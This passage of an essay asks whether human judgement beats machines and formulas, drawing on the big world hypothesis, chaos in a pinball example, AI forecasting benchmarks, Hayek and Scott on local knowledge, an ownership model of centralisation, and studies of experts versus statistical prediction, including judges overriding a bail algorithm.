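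*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) argues that larger computers will never solve this problem. It considers worlds like Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. Despite this simple rule, the grid can carry out any computation that a computer can, so a suitable pattern of cells could be an agent, with the rest of the grid as its environment. However large the pattern is, it is finite, and the paper proves that there will always be some behaviour it cannot produce.

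They also propose a measure of how well an agent keeps adapting, which they call *interactivity*. Let *K*(*x*) be the length of the shortest computer program that produces the sequence *x*, and *K*(*x* | *y*) the length of the shortest program that produces *x* when given *y*. Then

interactivity = *K*(future behaviour) − *K*(future behaviour | past behaviour).

An agent that repeats one action endlessly scores about zero on interactivity, because a very short program can produce its behaviour with or without knowledge of its past. An agent that flips coins also scores about zero, because its behaviour is complex but its past does not help to predict its future. A high score requires complex behaviour that builds on what came before. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent's capacity always limits its interactivity, and that more capacity allows more of it. They also prove that an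 agent trying to maximise their practical version of the measure does worse if it stops learning.

The last of these results depends heavily on the choice of goal. An agent whose goal is to keep learning obviously has to do so, but a benefits office wants correct decisions. If its applicants and rules stayed the same, a fixed model might be good enough. In real work, then, the case for continual learning comes mostly from changing circumstances. The proof about capacity doesn't depend on the goal in the same way and seems more secure.

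Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, contrasts the big world hypothesis with the more optimistic *platonic representation hypothesis*, according to which deep neural networks will keep converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The two are at opposite ends of a debate about how accurately anyone could simulate the world, but both could be partly true. Networks might become more alike while all leaving out the same details. One AI would then be less likely to catch another's mistakes, which would be a reason to want a reviewer who learned about the world in a different way.

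The reviewer doesn't have to be human for that, and humans are embedded agents too. A person's memory adds to what a machine can store, but so does more hardware. The world is too large for any single agent to know everything, but that doesn't establish which agent should decide.

### Chaos

An agent with an accurate model and plenty of memory may still be unable to predict the future. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of everything in it, and for which the future would be as certain as the past. Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that even if the laws of nature fix the future exactly, approximate knowledge of the present does not always give approximate knowledge of the future. In a *chaotic* system, small errors grow exponentially. Weather simulations, for example,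 predict fairly well for a few days, but after about ten they are worse than guessing from historical records for the same place.

Heninger (2023) works out a simpler case, a pinball bouncing between three round disks. Each disk has a radius *R* of 2 cm, and neighbouring disks are a distance *L* of 5 cm apart. The board is flat and frictionless, and the ball loses no speed when it bounces. Predicting its path takes only school geometry.

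Suppose the ball hits a disk at a distance *b* from dead centre. The surface there is tilted by an angle *θ*, where *b* = *R* sin *θ*, and the ball's direction changes by 2*θ*. Now suppose that the prediction of *b* is off by a tiny amount, *db*. The angle is then off by *dθ* = *db* / (*R* cos *θ*), and the predicted and actual paths leave the disk at an angle of 2*dθ* to each other. By the time the ball has travelled the distance *L* to the next disk, the paths are 2*L* *dθ* apart. Since cos *θ* is never more than 1,

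new error ≥ (2*L* / *R*) × old error = 5 × old error.

Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five. The table shows how quickly the error grows from a starting value the width of an atom (about a ten-millionth of a millimetre) and from one 1,000 times smaller.

| Bounces | Error starting from an atom's width | Error starting from 1,000 times less |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 0.00006 mm | 0.00000006 mm |
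| 8 | 0.04 mm | 0.00004 mm |
| 12 | 24 mm | 0.02 mm |
| 16 | ball lost | 15 mm |

After 12 bounces the error is larger than the radius of a disk, so the ball might hit the next disk in the middle or miss it altogether. Measuring 1,000 times more precisely adds only about four predictable bounces, because the error grows fivefold with each bounce and so grows 625-fold in four. Measuring a million times more precisely would add eight or nine.

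Heninger says that quantum mechanics prevents anyone from placing the ball more precisely than an atom's width, so no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces. That limit seems too strict, because quantum mechanics allows an object as heavy as a steel ball to have a far more definite position. A more practical obstacle is that real disks are made of atoms, so they aren't smooth circles at that scale. But the exact limit hardly matters, because each extra bounce requires five times the precision, and even a superintelligent AI would soon run out of ways to improve it.

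Heninger also concludes that without being able to predict, "you cannot plan a strategy that allows you to perform consistently well". His critics reply, and he acknowledges, that good pinball players do perform consistently well. These players catch the ball on a flipper, let it settle, and aim for a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to the flipper. This keeps the ball away from places where it would bounce 12 times, so they rarely need to know where it would be after that many bounces.

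A planner can also control what it can't predict if it can correct errors quickly enough. Suppose a camera and a small magnet could correct the pinball's path to within a millimetre after every bounce. The error would grow to roughly 5 mm by the next bounce, or a little more after a glancing hit, before the magnet brought it back to 1 mm. This could keep the ball on course for thousands of bounces, although nobody could predict its path for more than a dozen without the magnet. Engineers do something similar when they use fast magnetic controls to hold turbulent plasma in place in an experimental fusion reactor.

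Often it's enough to be ready for whatever happens. Nobody can say whether it will rain in a particular town on a given afternoon three months from now, but a builder can still put a roof on the house. Heninger and Johnson note that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable when its details are not, so a planner can prepare for the usual range of outcomes. Preparing is difficult in systems whose statistics also change unpredictably.

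So chaos limits forecasts much more than it limits competence. It still matters when an agent can't steer events or prepare for every outcome, and has to bet on one. A government deciding whether to order an evacuation three weeks before a possible storm would face this problem whether a meteorologist or a superintelligent AI advised it. Control can also be unwelcome, since an AI might make people's behaviour easier to predict by restricting their choices, without doing them any good.

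### Whether forecasting has a ceiling

If some events are partly unpredictable, people may already predict them nearly as well as anything could. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They think that AI far surpasses people at chess because chess rewards fast calculation, which few real tasks do. In many real tasks, they think, chance makes some error unavoidable, and people already make little more than that minimum. They predict that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially when the humans work in teams with simple tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

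A small calculation shows what unavoidable error means. Forecasters often use the squared difference between the probability they gave and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose an event really has a 70% chance of happening. A forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21,

where lower is better. No other answer has a better expected score. A forecaster who says 60% can expect 0.22. Nearly all of both scores is luck, and it would take a great many questions to show which forecaster was better.

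But the 70% depends on what the forecaster knows. Someone who has seen a reliable private poll might correctly put the chance at 95%, and could then expect a score of about 0.05. So each body of evidence limits how accurate a forecast can be, and a forecaster can sometimes raise that limit by finding more evidence. To show that people are near the limit for elections, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to show that people already use all the evidence an AI could gather.

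AI forecasters have caught up with people surprisingly quickly. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of its best AI forecasting programs, or bots, with a team of ten professional human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the humans led by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference well within the range of chance. They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

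ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records of predicting world events. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reported in July that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. On questions taken from prediction markets and similar platforms, which often concern one-off events, a system from Cassi AI became the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

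The superforecasters had last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, so the comparison with newer systems relied on a statistical extrapolation. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in its reply, *Not So Fast*, that this compared improving machines with a human record that was no longer being updated. The objection is fair, and the Forecasting Research Institute had listed the problem among its own caveats. The objection does not apply to the Metaculus results, in which people and bots competed in the same season and finished almost level.

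Live tournaments open to the public have produced similar results. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, August 2026) reported that a bot was leading the Metaculus Cup and that AI agents held five of the top ten places, with the season still under way. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had written a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best people.

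None of this refutes Narayanan and Kapoor, since the bots have matched trained humans but not meaningfully outperformed them. It doesn't confirm the ceiling either, because scores that rose to the human level over two years might stop there or keep rising. The bots' small gain between spring and summer 2026 was not statistically significant, which could be an early sign of a ceiling or just noise.

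*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's market questions, gives the best evidence for a limit somewhere near current performance. Forecasters receive the current market price with each question and could repeat it as their answer. By 11 August 2026, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters. Among those with enough settled questions to judge, 442 did worse than the price, and none clearly beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of forecasters tested. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

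That suggests the market price is hard to improve on. It combines what many traders know, and some of them may have information that the tested forecasters lacked. An AI that gathered evidence more widely might still forecast better.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the ceiling on forecasting accuracy, it strengthens the case for replacing human forecasters more than it weakens it. A machine only has to match people to replace them, and if people are already near the best possible score, they have little room to do better than a machine that has caught up. People might still be better on particular questions, which would not show up in average scores, but the ceiling would give no reason to expect that.

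The other limits apply to people too. People are smaller than the world they live in, see few one-in-a-thousand events, and lose track of a pinball long before the twelfth bounce. If a case is too hard for a machine only because it is too hard for anyone, keeping a person in reserve will not help. A person can help when they know a fact the machine lacks, and there will be many such facts because no agent can be everywhere or remember everything. For example, a shelter worker may know this morning that a letter never arrived, even though no central record shows it. The economist Friedrich Hayek based his case against central planning on this kind of knowledge.

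## Whether local knowledge can be collected and used from a distance

In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a central board with enough information could run an economy efficiently by setting prices and production targets. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek replied that no board could ever have enough, because the facts it would need are scattered among millions of people in incomplete and often contradictory fragments.

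Hayek accepted that a committee of experts might have all the relevant scientific knowledge. He was concerned with more ordinary facts, which he called knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, a shipper makes a living by knowing which cargo steamers are about to sail half empty. A manager knows of a machine that nobody is fully using, or of surplus stock that could fill a gap in supplies.

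In 1945, people had to turn such facts into statistics to report them to a board, which lumped together things that differed in place and quality. A report of 400 tonnes of coal in a district, for example, would not show that 50 of them lay behind a flooded road. Applying the omission argument to an economy, Hayek concluded that the board would have to leave decisions that depend on such details to the "man on the spot".

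The man on the spot knows little about the rest of the world, but Hayek thought that prices give him enough information. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises and users economise, though almost none of them know which happened. A price is therefore an extremely simple model. Reamer (2024), in *Markets and Metis*, points out that Hayek admired prices for leaving so much out, and that this has drawbacks. Someone who buys eggs from a neighbour can see how she keeps her hens, but a supermarket price doesn't include that information. Hayek accepted simplified models as long as people who knew the details made the decisions.

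Hayek's essay leaves some room for AI. A modern database can list every heap of coal separately, with its location and condition, so his point about statistics is weaker than it was. He also wrote that people's local knowledge is of use only if the decisions are left to them or made with their "active coöperation". If every shipper told an AI each morning about their empty space, the AI would have their cooperation and could make the decisions itself.

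Whether local knowledge can be collected and used from a distance depends on why it is local. It may simply be scattered, so someone has to go round asking for it. The people who have it may be unable to put it into words. It may be out of date by the time it arrives, or it may not exist until people act and trade.

### Skills that nobody can write down

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." His best-known example was that people recognise a familiar face among thousands but usually cannot say how. People could not pass on this tacit knowledge in a morning phone call, because they struggle to put it into words.

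The political scientist James C. Scott used the Greek word *metis* for a similar kind of knowledge, practical skill that comes from experience, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Ramkumar (2026) collects his examples in *James C. Scott on mêtis*. One is riding a bicycle, which hardly any beginner could do on the first try, however good the written instructions. In another, workers in a long dispute at Caterpillar, a maker of heavy equipment, put pressure on the company by following the engineers' procedures exactly, knowing that this would slow production and lower quality.

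Scott also describes an early attempt to replace machinists with programmed tools. He thinks it failed because its designers left out the small adjustments that experienced operators make as the temperature, the material and the machine vary. One operator complained that all you could do automatically was "produce scrap". But computer-controlled machine tools are now standard in factories, and many have probes that measure the part and the wear on the cutter. People still set these machines up, but engineers recovered much of the missing skill by adding sensors.

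The economist Brad DeLong, reviewing Scott's book in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (1999), argued that its key arguments were really Hayek's. Reamer finds an important difference. Hayek's shipper could state his fact in one sentence, but it becomes useless once the steamer sails, whereas a machinist's skill stays useful for years but nobody can state it. Faster reporting would help others use the shipper's fact, but not the machinist's skill.

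It can be hard to tell which kind of knowledge someone has. While Scott was living in a Malaysian village, large red ants were destroying the fruit of a mango tree. Mat Isa, the elderly head of the household, knew that small black ants were enemies of the red ants, and that black-ant queens would lay eggs in dead nipah palm leaves that had curled into tubes. He set out dried fronds for several weeks until they were full of eggs, then placed them against the tree. The black ants defeated the red ants and had no interest in the fruit, so the crop was saved.

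Mat Isa explained his method as soon as Scott asked, though it looks like the sort of knowledge outsiders can never have. Scott thought that no agricultural official would have known the method and that most would not have thought to ask. The knowledge could have been collected earlier, but nobody had done it. Now that it is in a book, a language model can pass it on to a mango grower anywhere, although someone on site will still have to look for black ants.

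Where people can't explain what they do, a machine may be able to learn from examples. Software now recognises faces at least as well as people do, without being told how people do it. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer-support agents who received an AI assistant. According to NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI*, agents who got the assistant in their fifth month were resolving about 3.2 problems an hour by their tenth month, compared with about 2.6 for agents who never had it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, cite the study as evidence that AI can extract workplace know-how from records of experts at work.

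Customer support is a favourable case for collecting local knowledge, because the transcript contains nearly everything the expert responds to. A machine that learned from a video of a machinist would miss the vibration she feels through her hands. The agents in the study also still dealt with the customers themselves. The result is therefore evidence that a machine can pass skill from some workers to others, but full replacement would require more than that.

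### A forest planted to match its map

Scott's most famous example, from the opening chapter of *Seeing Like a State*, is forestry in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony. Officials wanted to know how much revenue the state's forests would yield each year. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants walking side by side through a sample plot with boxes of nails in five colours, one for each size of tree. They marked every tree with a matching nail, so he could count the trees of each size by subtracting the leftover nails from the number they had started with. Mathematicians calculated the saleable wood in a standard tree of each size, and officials could then use tables to estimate the timber in a whole forest.

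The tables left out the leaves that peasants fed to their animals, the bark they used for medicines, and nearly all the plants and insects. The omissions did no harm while the tables only described the forest, but foresters then began to change the forest to match the tables. They cleared the undergrowth and planted straight rows of same-aged trees of one species, often Norway spruce.

The first crop took around eighty years to mature and did so well that foresters all over the world copied the method. Later crops were worse, and a forestry expert whom Scott quotes put the loss of production at 20 to 30% over two or three generations of pure spruce. The first crop had apparently been living off soil that the old mixed forest had built up. Foresters tried to replace some of what was missing by putting up nesting boxes and raising colonies of ants, which local schoolchildren looked after.

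This is a strong example of an omitted detail that mattered, but a weaker example of local knowledge. The peasants knew many uses of the forest that the tables ignored, but nothing in Scott's account suggests that any of them could have predicted what would happen to the soil. He says the processes are still not fully understood. If the peasants had been left in charge, they might have kept the mixed forest for grazing and firewood and saved the soil by accident. Long-established customs can embody experience that nobody can explain, as Hayek and Scott both believed. That is a good reason to be careful about abolishing them, but it applies whether the person or machine making the decision is near or far.

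Another of Scott's cases, which DeLong retells, is the first railway from Paris to Strasbourg. An official named Victor Legrand drew it straight across the plateau of Brie, far from the populated valley of the Marne, and it proved ruinously expensive. The missing knowledge was where people lived, which local people knew and anyone with a census would also have known.

In a 1999 review of Scott's book for the London Review of Books, the economist Paul Seabright complained that Scott never makes clear whether Germany would have been better off without scientific forestry, and that "failed" in the subtitle can mean anything from falling short of the planners' hopes to doing more harm than good. Seabright's counterexample is a vineyard in the Languedoc. A couple with no experience of making wine bought it in the early 1970s and followed two professors' advice on soil, vines and method. A leading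 guide compared their 1978 vintage to Château Lafite. Seabright thinks that people dislike such stories and prefer ones in which textbook knowledge fails, though they set this preference aside when they board an aeroplane.

He adds that local knowledge is sometimes wrong. In many poor countries, traditional practice allowed people to cut umbilical cords with dirty, rusting sickles, and infant mortality fell largely because modern hygiene replaced such customs. Scott himself doubted that people are attached to metis for its own sake. He was sure that Mat Isa would have used a cheap pesticide if he had found one in the local shop.

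A distant controller can also avoid needing local knowledge by making every place alike. Scott describes how large American poultry firms supply farmers with chicks, feed and medicine, and require them to put up a building of a fixed design and follow a fixed timetable. One specialist can then inspect a hundred farms. Much automation similarly works because someone has removed the variation that the machine couldn't have handled. This causes problems when the variation was useful, as it was in the forest.

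### When headquarters should take over

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig turn Hayek's argument into a mathematical model of ownership and ask what changes if AI can transfer local knowledge. The simplest version has a headquarters and two cafés, each with its own manager. A manager can put effort into learning what the neighbourhood likes, but no contract can specify this effort in advance because nobody can foresee everything that will come up. How much effort she makes therefore depends on how much she expects to benefit, which depends on who owns the café's ovens.

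In the model, her knowledge is an asset, like the ovens, and each café's ovens are worth nothing without it. In the first case, she cannot transfer this knowledge. If headquarters owns the ovens, it cannot use them without her, so owning them does not increase its incentive to invest. But she then has nothing to fall back on if the two sides fail to agree, so she puts less effort into learning. Total output is therefore higher if she owns the ovens, which is Hayek's conclusion about the man on the spot.

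Now suppose that AI can extract her knowledge, so that headquarters can own it along with the ovens. The result depends on two numbers:

- The coordination gain, *L*, is how many times more valuable a little extra effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés' assets together. If *L* is 1, there is no gain.
- Local autonomy, *a*, is the share of that extra value that a manager could produce without headquarters, when she has her own café's assets. It runs from 0 to 1.

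Each party receives its *Shapley value*, which is its average contribution over all the orders in which the three could have joined the business. In half of these orders, a manager joins before headquarters and contributes only what she could produce alone. In a sixth, she joins after headquarters but before the other manager. In the remaining third, she joins last, and in the model her contribution is then the same whoever owns the assets.

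Let *v* be the value of a little extra effort when one manager and headquarters work with one café's assets. The parts of the manager's reward that depend on ownership are then

managers own the assets: *v*/6 + *av*/2

headquarters owns the assets: *Lv*/6.

The manager has more incentive to invest under central ownership when *L* > 1 + 3*a*. Headquarters never has less incentive to invest when it owns everything, so above this threshold both sides invest more and central ownership produces more in total. If a manager could produce a fifth of the value alone (*a* = 0.2), the threshold is 1.6.

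A real headquarters has many sites and limited attention. Let *N* be the number of sites and *K* the number that headquarters can process in time to coordinate them. If all the managers are alike, central ownership wins when

*L* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *a*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

| Sites (*N*) | Sites processed (*K*) | *L* must exceed, if *a* = 0.2 | *L* must exceed, if *a* = 0.8 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
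| 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 1 | 12.4 | 19.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 12.0 | 18.2 |

Halving *K* doubles the threshold, because headquarters gets no coordination gain from the sites it cannot process, so the gain at the other sites has to be larger. A human planner with a hundred cafés and time to think about ten would need an implausibly large coordination gain. An AI that could think about all hundred would need a gain of only about 20% if *a* is 0.2. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to favour central control partly because it can read and process so much at once.

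Central ownership is better above the threshold, but it may also be better below it, for instance if headquarters' own investment is especially valuable. So nobody can use the table to prove that a café should stay independent.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume the point that matters most for Hayek's argument, which is that AI can transfer local knowledge and work out what would follow. They give reasons for the assumption, such as digitised records and software that learns from experts, but their equations cannot test it. The business in the model also depends on the managers' effort even after headquarters takes over. The model is about who should control the assets, so a company could pass every threshold in the table and still rely on people in all its cafés.

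### Cookies and supermarkets

Some companies took decisions away from local managers long before modern AI. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies installed a system that used live forecasts of customer numbers to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake, whether to call in more staff and when to hand out free samples. "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan," said the company's co-founder, Debbi Fields.

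Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987 to track sales of each product in each store. By 1991 its computers were generating orders for individual stores, and central managers decided what each store would stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig write that a local shopkeeper might once have known better than any distant executive which customer always buys peppermint ice cream, but that machine learning on detailed sales data can reverse this advantage. They report that the four largest American retailers' share of sales grew from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%.

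The two companies are good evidence that a centre can use scattered or short-lived knowledge if it shows up in sales records. They are weaker evidence about tacit skill, since the shops kept their staff, who dealt with whatever the plan had left out. The growth of large retailers is even weaker evidence, because chains may grow by buying more cheaply, and a large company can leave many decisions to its branches.

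A till also records only some of what happens. It shows that a customer bought vanilla, but not that she wanted peppermint and found the shelf empty. A shopkeeper who heard her sigh would know, but headquarters would have no reason to suspect a problem. A traffic signal that relies only on its loop has the same limitation.

### Knowledge that does not exist until someone acts

Some economists in Hayek's tradition, including Steven Phelan and Nikolai Wenzel in 2023 and Lynne Kiesling, object that more computing power cannot supply knowledge that arises only when people act. Someone thinking of opening a bakery doesn't know what the neighbours would pay for a loaf, and neither do the neighbours until they see the loaf and its price and have to decide what to give up for it. Similarly, the price of tin results from thousands of offers, so there is no price for a computer to collect before anyone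 has made an offer.

This is a serious objection to replacing markets with a plan, no matter how powerful the planner's computer is. Walmart is not a counterexample, because it plans its own operations but buys and sells at prices that depend on everyone else. Reamer describes the corporation as an "island of central planning in the sea of market prices". If a single plan covered the whole economy, the planner would no longer have those market prices to use.

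But nothing in this objection requires the baker to be human, because an AI can act as well as calculate. It could rent the bakery, offer three kinds of loaf at different prices and see what sells, creating knowledge the same way a human baker does. It would need customers who were free to refuse the bread, and probably competitors too, since their prices also contain information.

The same reply covers skills that people learn only by practising. Nobody can learn to ride a bicycle from a manual, but a robot can learn as people do, by trying and falling off. Practice is a bigger problem when mistakes cause serious damage. Someone learning to pilot ships into a harbour cannot find the sandbanks by repeatedly running aground, so human and machine learners both have to rely on simulators and on watching experienced pilots.

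Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention a 2025 trial in which the AI company Anthropic let a language model make every key decision for a small shop. The model made some comically bad choices and failed to make a profit, though people also lose money on small shops. This was one early trial, and developers have since greatly improved on the model it used.

### People who keep what they know to themselves

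People sometimes choose not to share what they know. Scott notes that craft guilds, and sometimes whole communities, have guarded their skills because a monopoly was valuable. Frederick Taylor, the engineer who founded "scientific management" in American factories, wanted managers to gather their workmen's traditional knowledge and reduce it to rules and formulas, so that management could do all the planning. The workmen had good reason not to help, since their knowledge gave them some control over their work.

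Reamer reports a related argument by the anarchist writer Kevin Carson that employees who discover a better way to do something have little reason to reveal it if the company keeps all the gains. They have even less reason if they expect the company to use it to train their replacement.

An employer can avoid some of this by recording work instead of asking about it. But people can change how they work when they know a machine is learning from them. A machine trained on recordings of Caterpillar's workers during the dispute would have learned the slow way to build a tractor, with every step following the manual.

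Refusals like these don't show that a machine can't learn what the workers know. The issue is what workers get in return, and an employer could offer them a share of the savings or pay them for the data. The payments might have to continue, because this kind of knowledge goes out of date. If a company replaces all its support agents and then launches a new product, the AI will have no expert transcripts about that product and will have to learn what goes wrong without them.

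Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model contains a milder version of the same problem. When headquarters takes over a manager's café, she loses her fallback and therefore part of her reason to learn. Above the threshold, the gain from coordination outweighs this loss. But Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that people may see less point in acquiring skills if control becomes more concentrated across the economy.

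### A distant centre and a machine on the spot

Hayek asked whether one authority should plan for everybody or many people should each plan for themselves. If a separate machine replaced each of those people, his case against the single authority would still hold. It would no longer be a case for human judgement, though, because a machine on the spot might know what a central authority cannot.

In a harbour where the sandbanks shift from week to week, a computer in a distant capital might never have an up-to-date chart. A machine in the harbour, with its own depth sounder and cameras, could learn the harbour much as a local pilot does once it had recorded ships coming in for several years. It would not need to send that knowledge anywhere.

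Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list several limits to centralisation, some of which restrict only where a decision is made, not whether a machine can make it. Signals take time to travel, so a Mars rover has to make many of its own decisions and trading programs run close to the exchange. Separate AI agents also cannot write contracts that cover every eventuality, so each may need some authority to act when something unforeseen happens. That is a reason to distribute decisions, but not necessarily among people. Legal demands for human control differ because they do require people.

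Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, argues that AI may even strengthen local decision-makers. In many franchises, he says, headquarters holds most of the tacit knowledge, such as how to handle marketing and supply chains, while much of the work in the shop follows a manual. If AI makes that knowledge available to everyone, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. Goldfarb's argument is about where decisions will be made, and it assumes human owners with AI tools. He leaves open how much of the decision-making those owners would hand to the tools.

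Another of Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's limits does favour people, at least for now. Many fields have a long tail of rare situations with little or no data, where learned models tend to be weak. People often generalise better from a few examples, as when a toddler recognises elephants after seeing a couple of pictures. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite evidence that people keep an advantage in diagnosing rare diseases, but they expect such advantages to shrink as AI systems gather more data and learn to need less of it.

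Sensors may never be worth their cost in a village where something unusual happens once in ten years, but people already live there and will notice when it does. They could report it to an AI by phone and let the AI decide what to do.

Familiarity with a place also helps less when the place changes. Ramkumar, drawing on research into disasters, points out that new hazards can outpace the methods communities have developed for coping with old ones. Someone who has watched a river for forty years may be no better prepared than a stranger for a flood larger than any in living memory.

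## Whether people beat formulas in exceptional cases

Someone who lives beside a river or works in a shelter often notices things that no distant system has recorded, but this helps only if it leads to a better decision. Researchers have compared people's predictions with those of simple formulas since the 1920s, and the results cast doubt on the idea that people are valuable because they catch exceptions.

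### The professor with a broken leg

The American psychologist Paul Meehl made the comparison famous in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He used "clinical prediction" to mean an expert's informal judgement of a case, and "statistical prediction" to mean the use of a formula or table based on how often things have happened before. In the 1920s, for example, the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave prisoners in Illinois one point for each of 21 factors that favoured parole, such as having held a job. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that one of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 with fewer than five.

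Meehl restricted his question to predictions with a few possible answers, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend. He thought experts were indispensable for open-ended questions. He also assumed that the expert and the formula would have the same information. An obvious objection is that an expert may know something relevant that the formula omits. Suppose a table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will expect him to stay at home, but the table doesn't account for injuries.

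Meehl agreed that experts can spot such things. But they also sometimes believe a case is different when it isn't, so he wanted to count how often they are right when they make that claim. He thought we should ignore them if they are right less often than the table.

William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies comparing the two methods in 2000, and Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues reviewed 48 comparisons in 2006. Recht gives their results:

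| Review | Formula clearly better | About equal | People clearly better |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grove and colleagues | 46% | 48% | under 6% |
| Ægisdóttir and colleagues | 52% | 38% | 10% |

These figures look even worse for the experts given how much information they had. Grove and Meehl (1996) explain in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, an earlier account of the first review, that the experts had all the formula's information and more in most of the studies, and that the formula never had more than the experts. The experts therefore had plenty of chances to notice broken legs.

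In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted new students' grades after interviewing each student and reading an eight-page form that covered topics such as hobbies and whether the student had a quiet place to study at home. An equation that used only an aptitude score and high school grades predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

Grove and Meehl hoped to find areas in which experts excel. Only eight studies clearly favoured the experts, and these had nothing obvious in common. Grove and Meehl attributed these results to chance and to the experts' extra information.

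These reviews measure accuracy over all the cases in a study, so an expert who caught every real exception but did badly on routine cases would still score worse than the formula. The reviews also test people against formulas, whereas most proposals for keeping people involved would let them start from the formula's answer and occasionally override it.

### How catching every exception can make things worse

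Suppose the professor goes to the cinema on 900 of 1,000 Fridays. The formula always predicts that he will go, so it is right 900 times. On 20 of the other 100 Fridays, he has a broken leg. A friend who follows the formula except when the professor's leg is broken will be right 920 times.

Now suppose the friend also overrides the formula on a hunch on 50 ordinary Fridays, chosen more or less at random. The professor goes to the cinema on 900 of the 980 Fridays when his leg is fine, or about 92%, so around 46 of the hunches will be wrong and 4 will be right. The friend's score falls to about 878, below the formula's 900, even though she caught every exception and the formula caught none.

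When there are two possible answers and all mistakes are equally bad, overriding helps only if more than half of the overrides are right. Here, about 24 of the 70 overrides are right. The friend could have acted on 23 random hunches and still come out slightly ahead.

But the mistakes may not be equally bad. The friend makes about 122 mistakes, all on ordinary Fridays. The formula makes 80 on ordinary Fridays and 20 on Fridays when the professor has a broken leg. If missing a broken leg is more than about 2.1 times as bad as an ordinary mistake, the friend does better overall, even with the hunches counted. In a hospital, mistakes in exceptional cases could easily be that much worse. People who distrust averages would therefore do better to ask for a score that weights mistakes by how bad they are than to reject scoring.

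Whatever the weights, the formula doesn't fully replace the friend in the strict sense, since it gets 20 Fridays wrong that she gets right.

### Judges who override an algorithm

Bail hearings are a good place to study real overrides, because researchers can check the decisions against what defendants later did. In some American courts, an algorithm estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. It then recommends release or detention, but the judge can override the recommendation. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better.

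The study took place in a large mid-Atlantic US city, where the law allowed judges to consider only the risk of this kind of misconduct. Even so, scoring the judges was difficult, because nobody finds out what a detained defendant would have done if released, and a lenient judge sees more misconduct than a strict one just by releasing more people.

Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 70% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 70% with the lowest risk scores. Some of those defendants had stayed in jail, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have behaved. They used the trend from stricter to more lenient judges, who saw similar defendants because the court assigned cases more or less at random.

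According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the study, the judges overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. In the 2023 working paper, Angelova and colleagues estimated that the overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. For nearly 70% of the judges, the overrides were no better than random.

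The better judges had similar politics to the others and about as much experience, but they were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have done better because of how they used information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

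The worse judges also overreacted to vivid events. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent felony while out on bail, they released fewer of the other defendants who came before them. Their release rate fell by as much as about 12 percentage points, according to the graph in NBER's summary, while the better judges showed no such drop.

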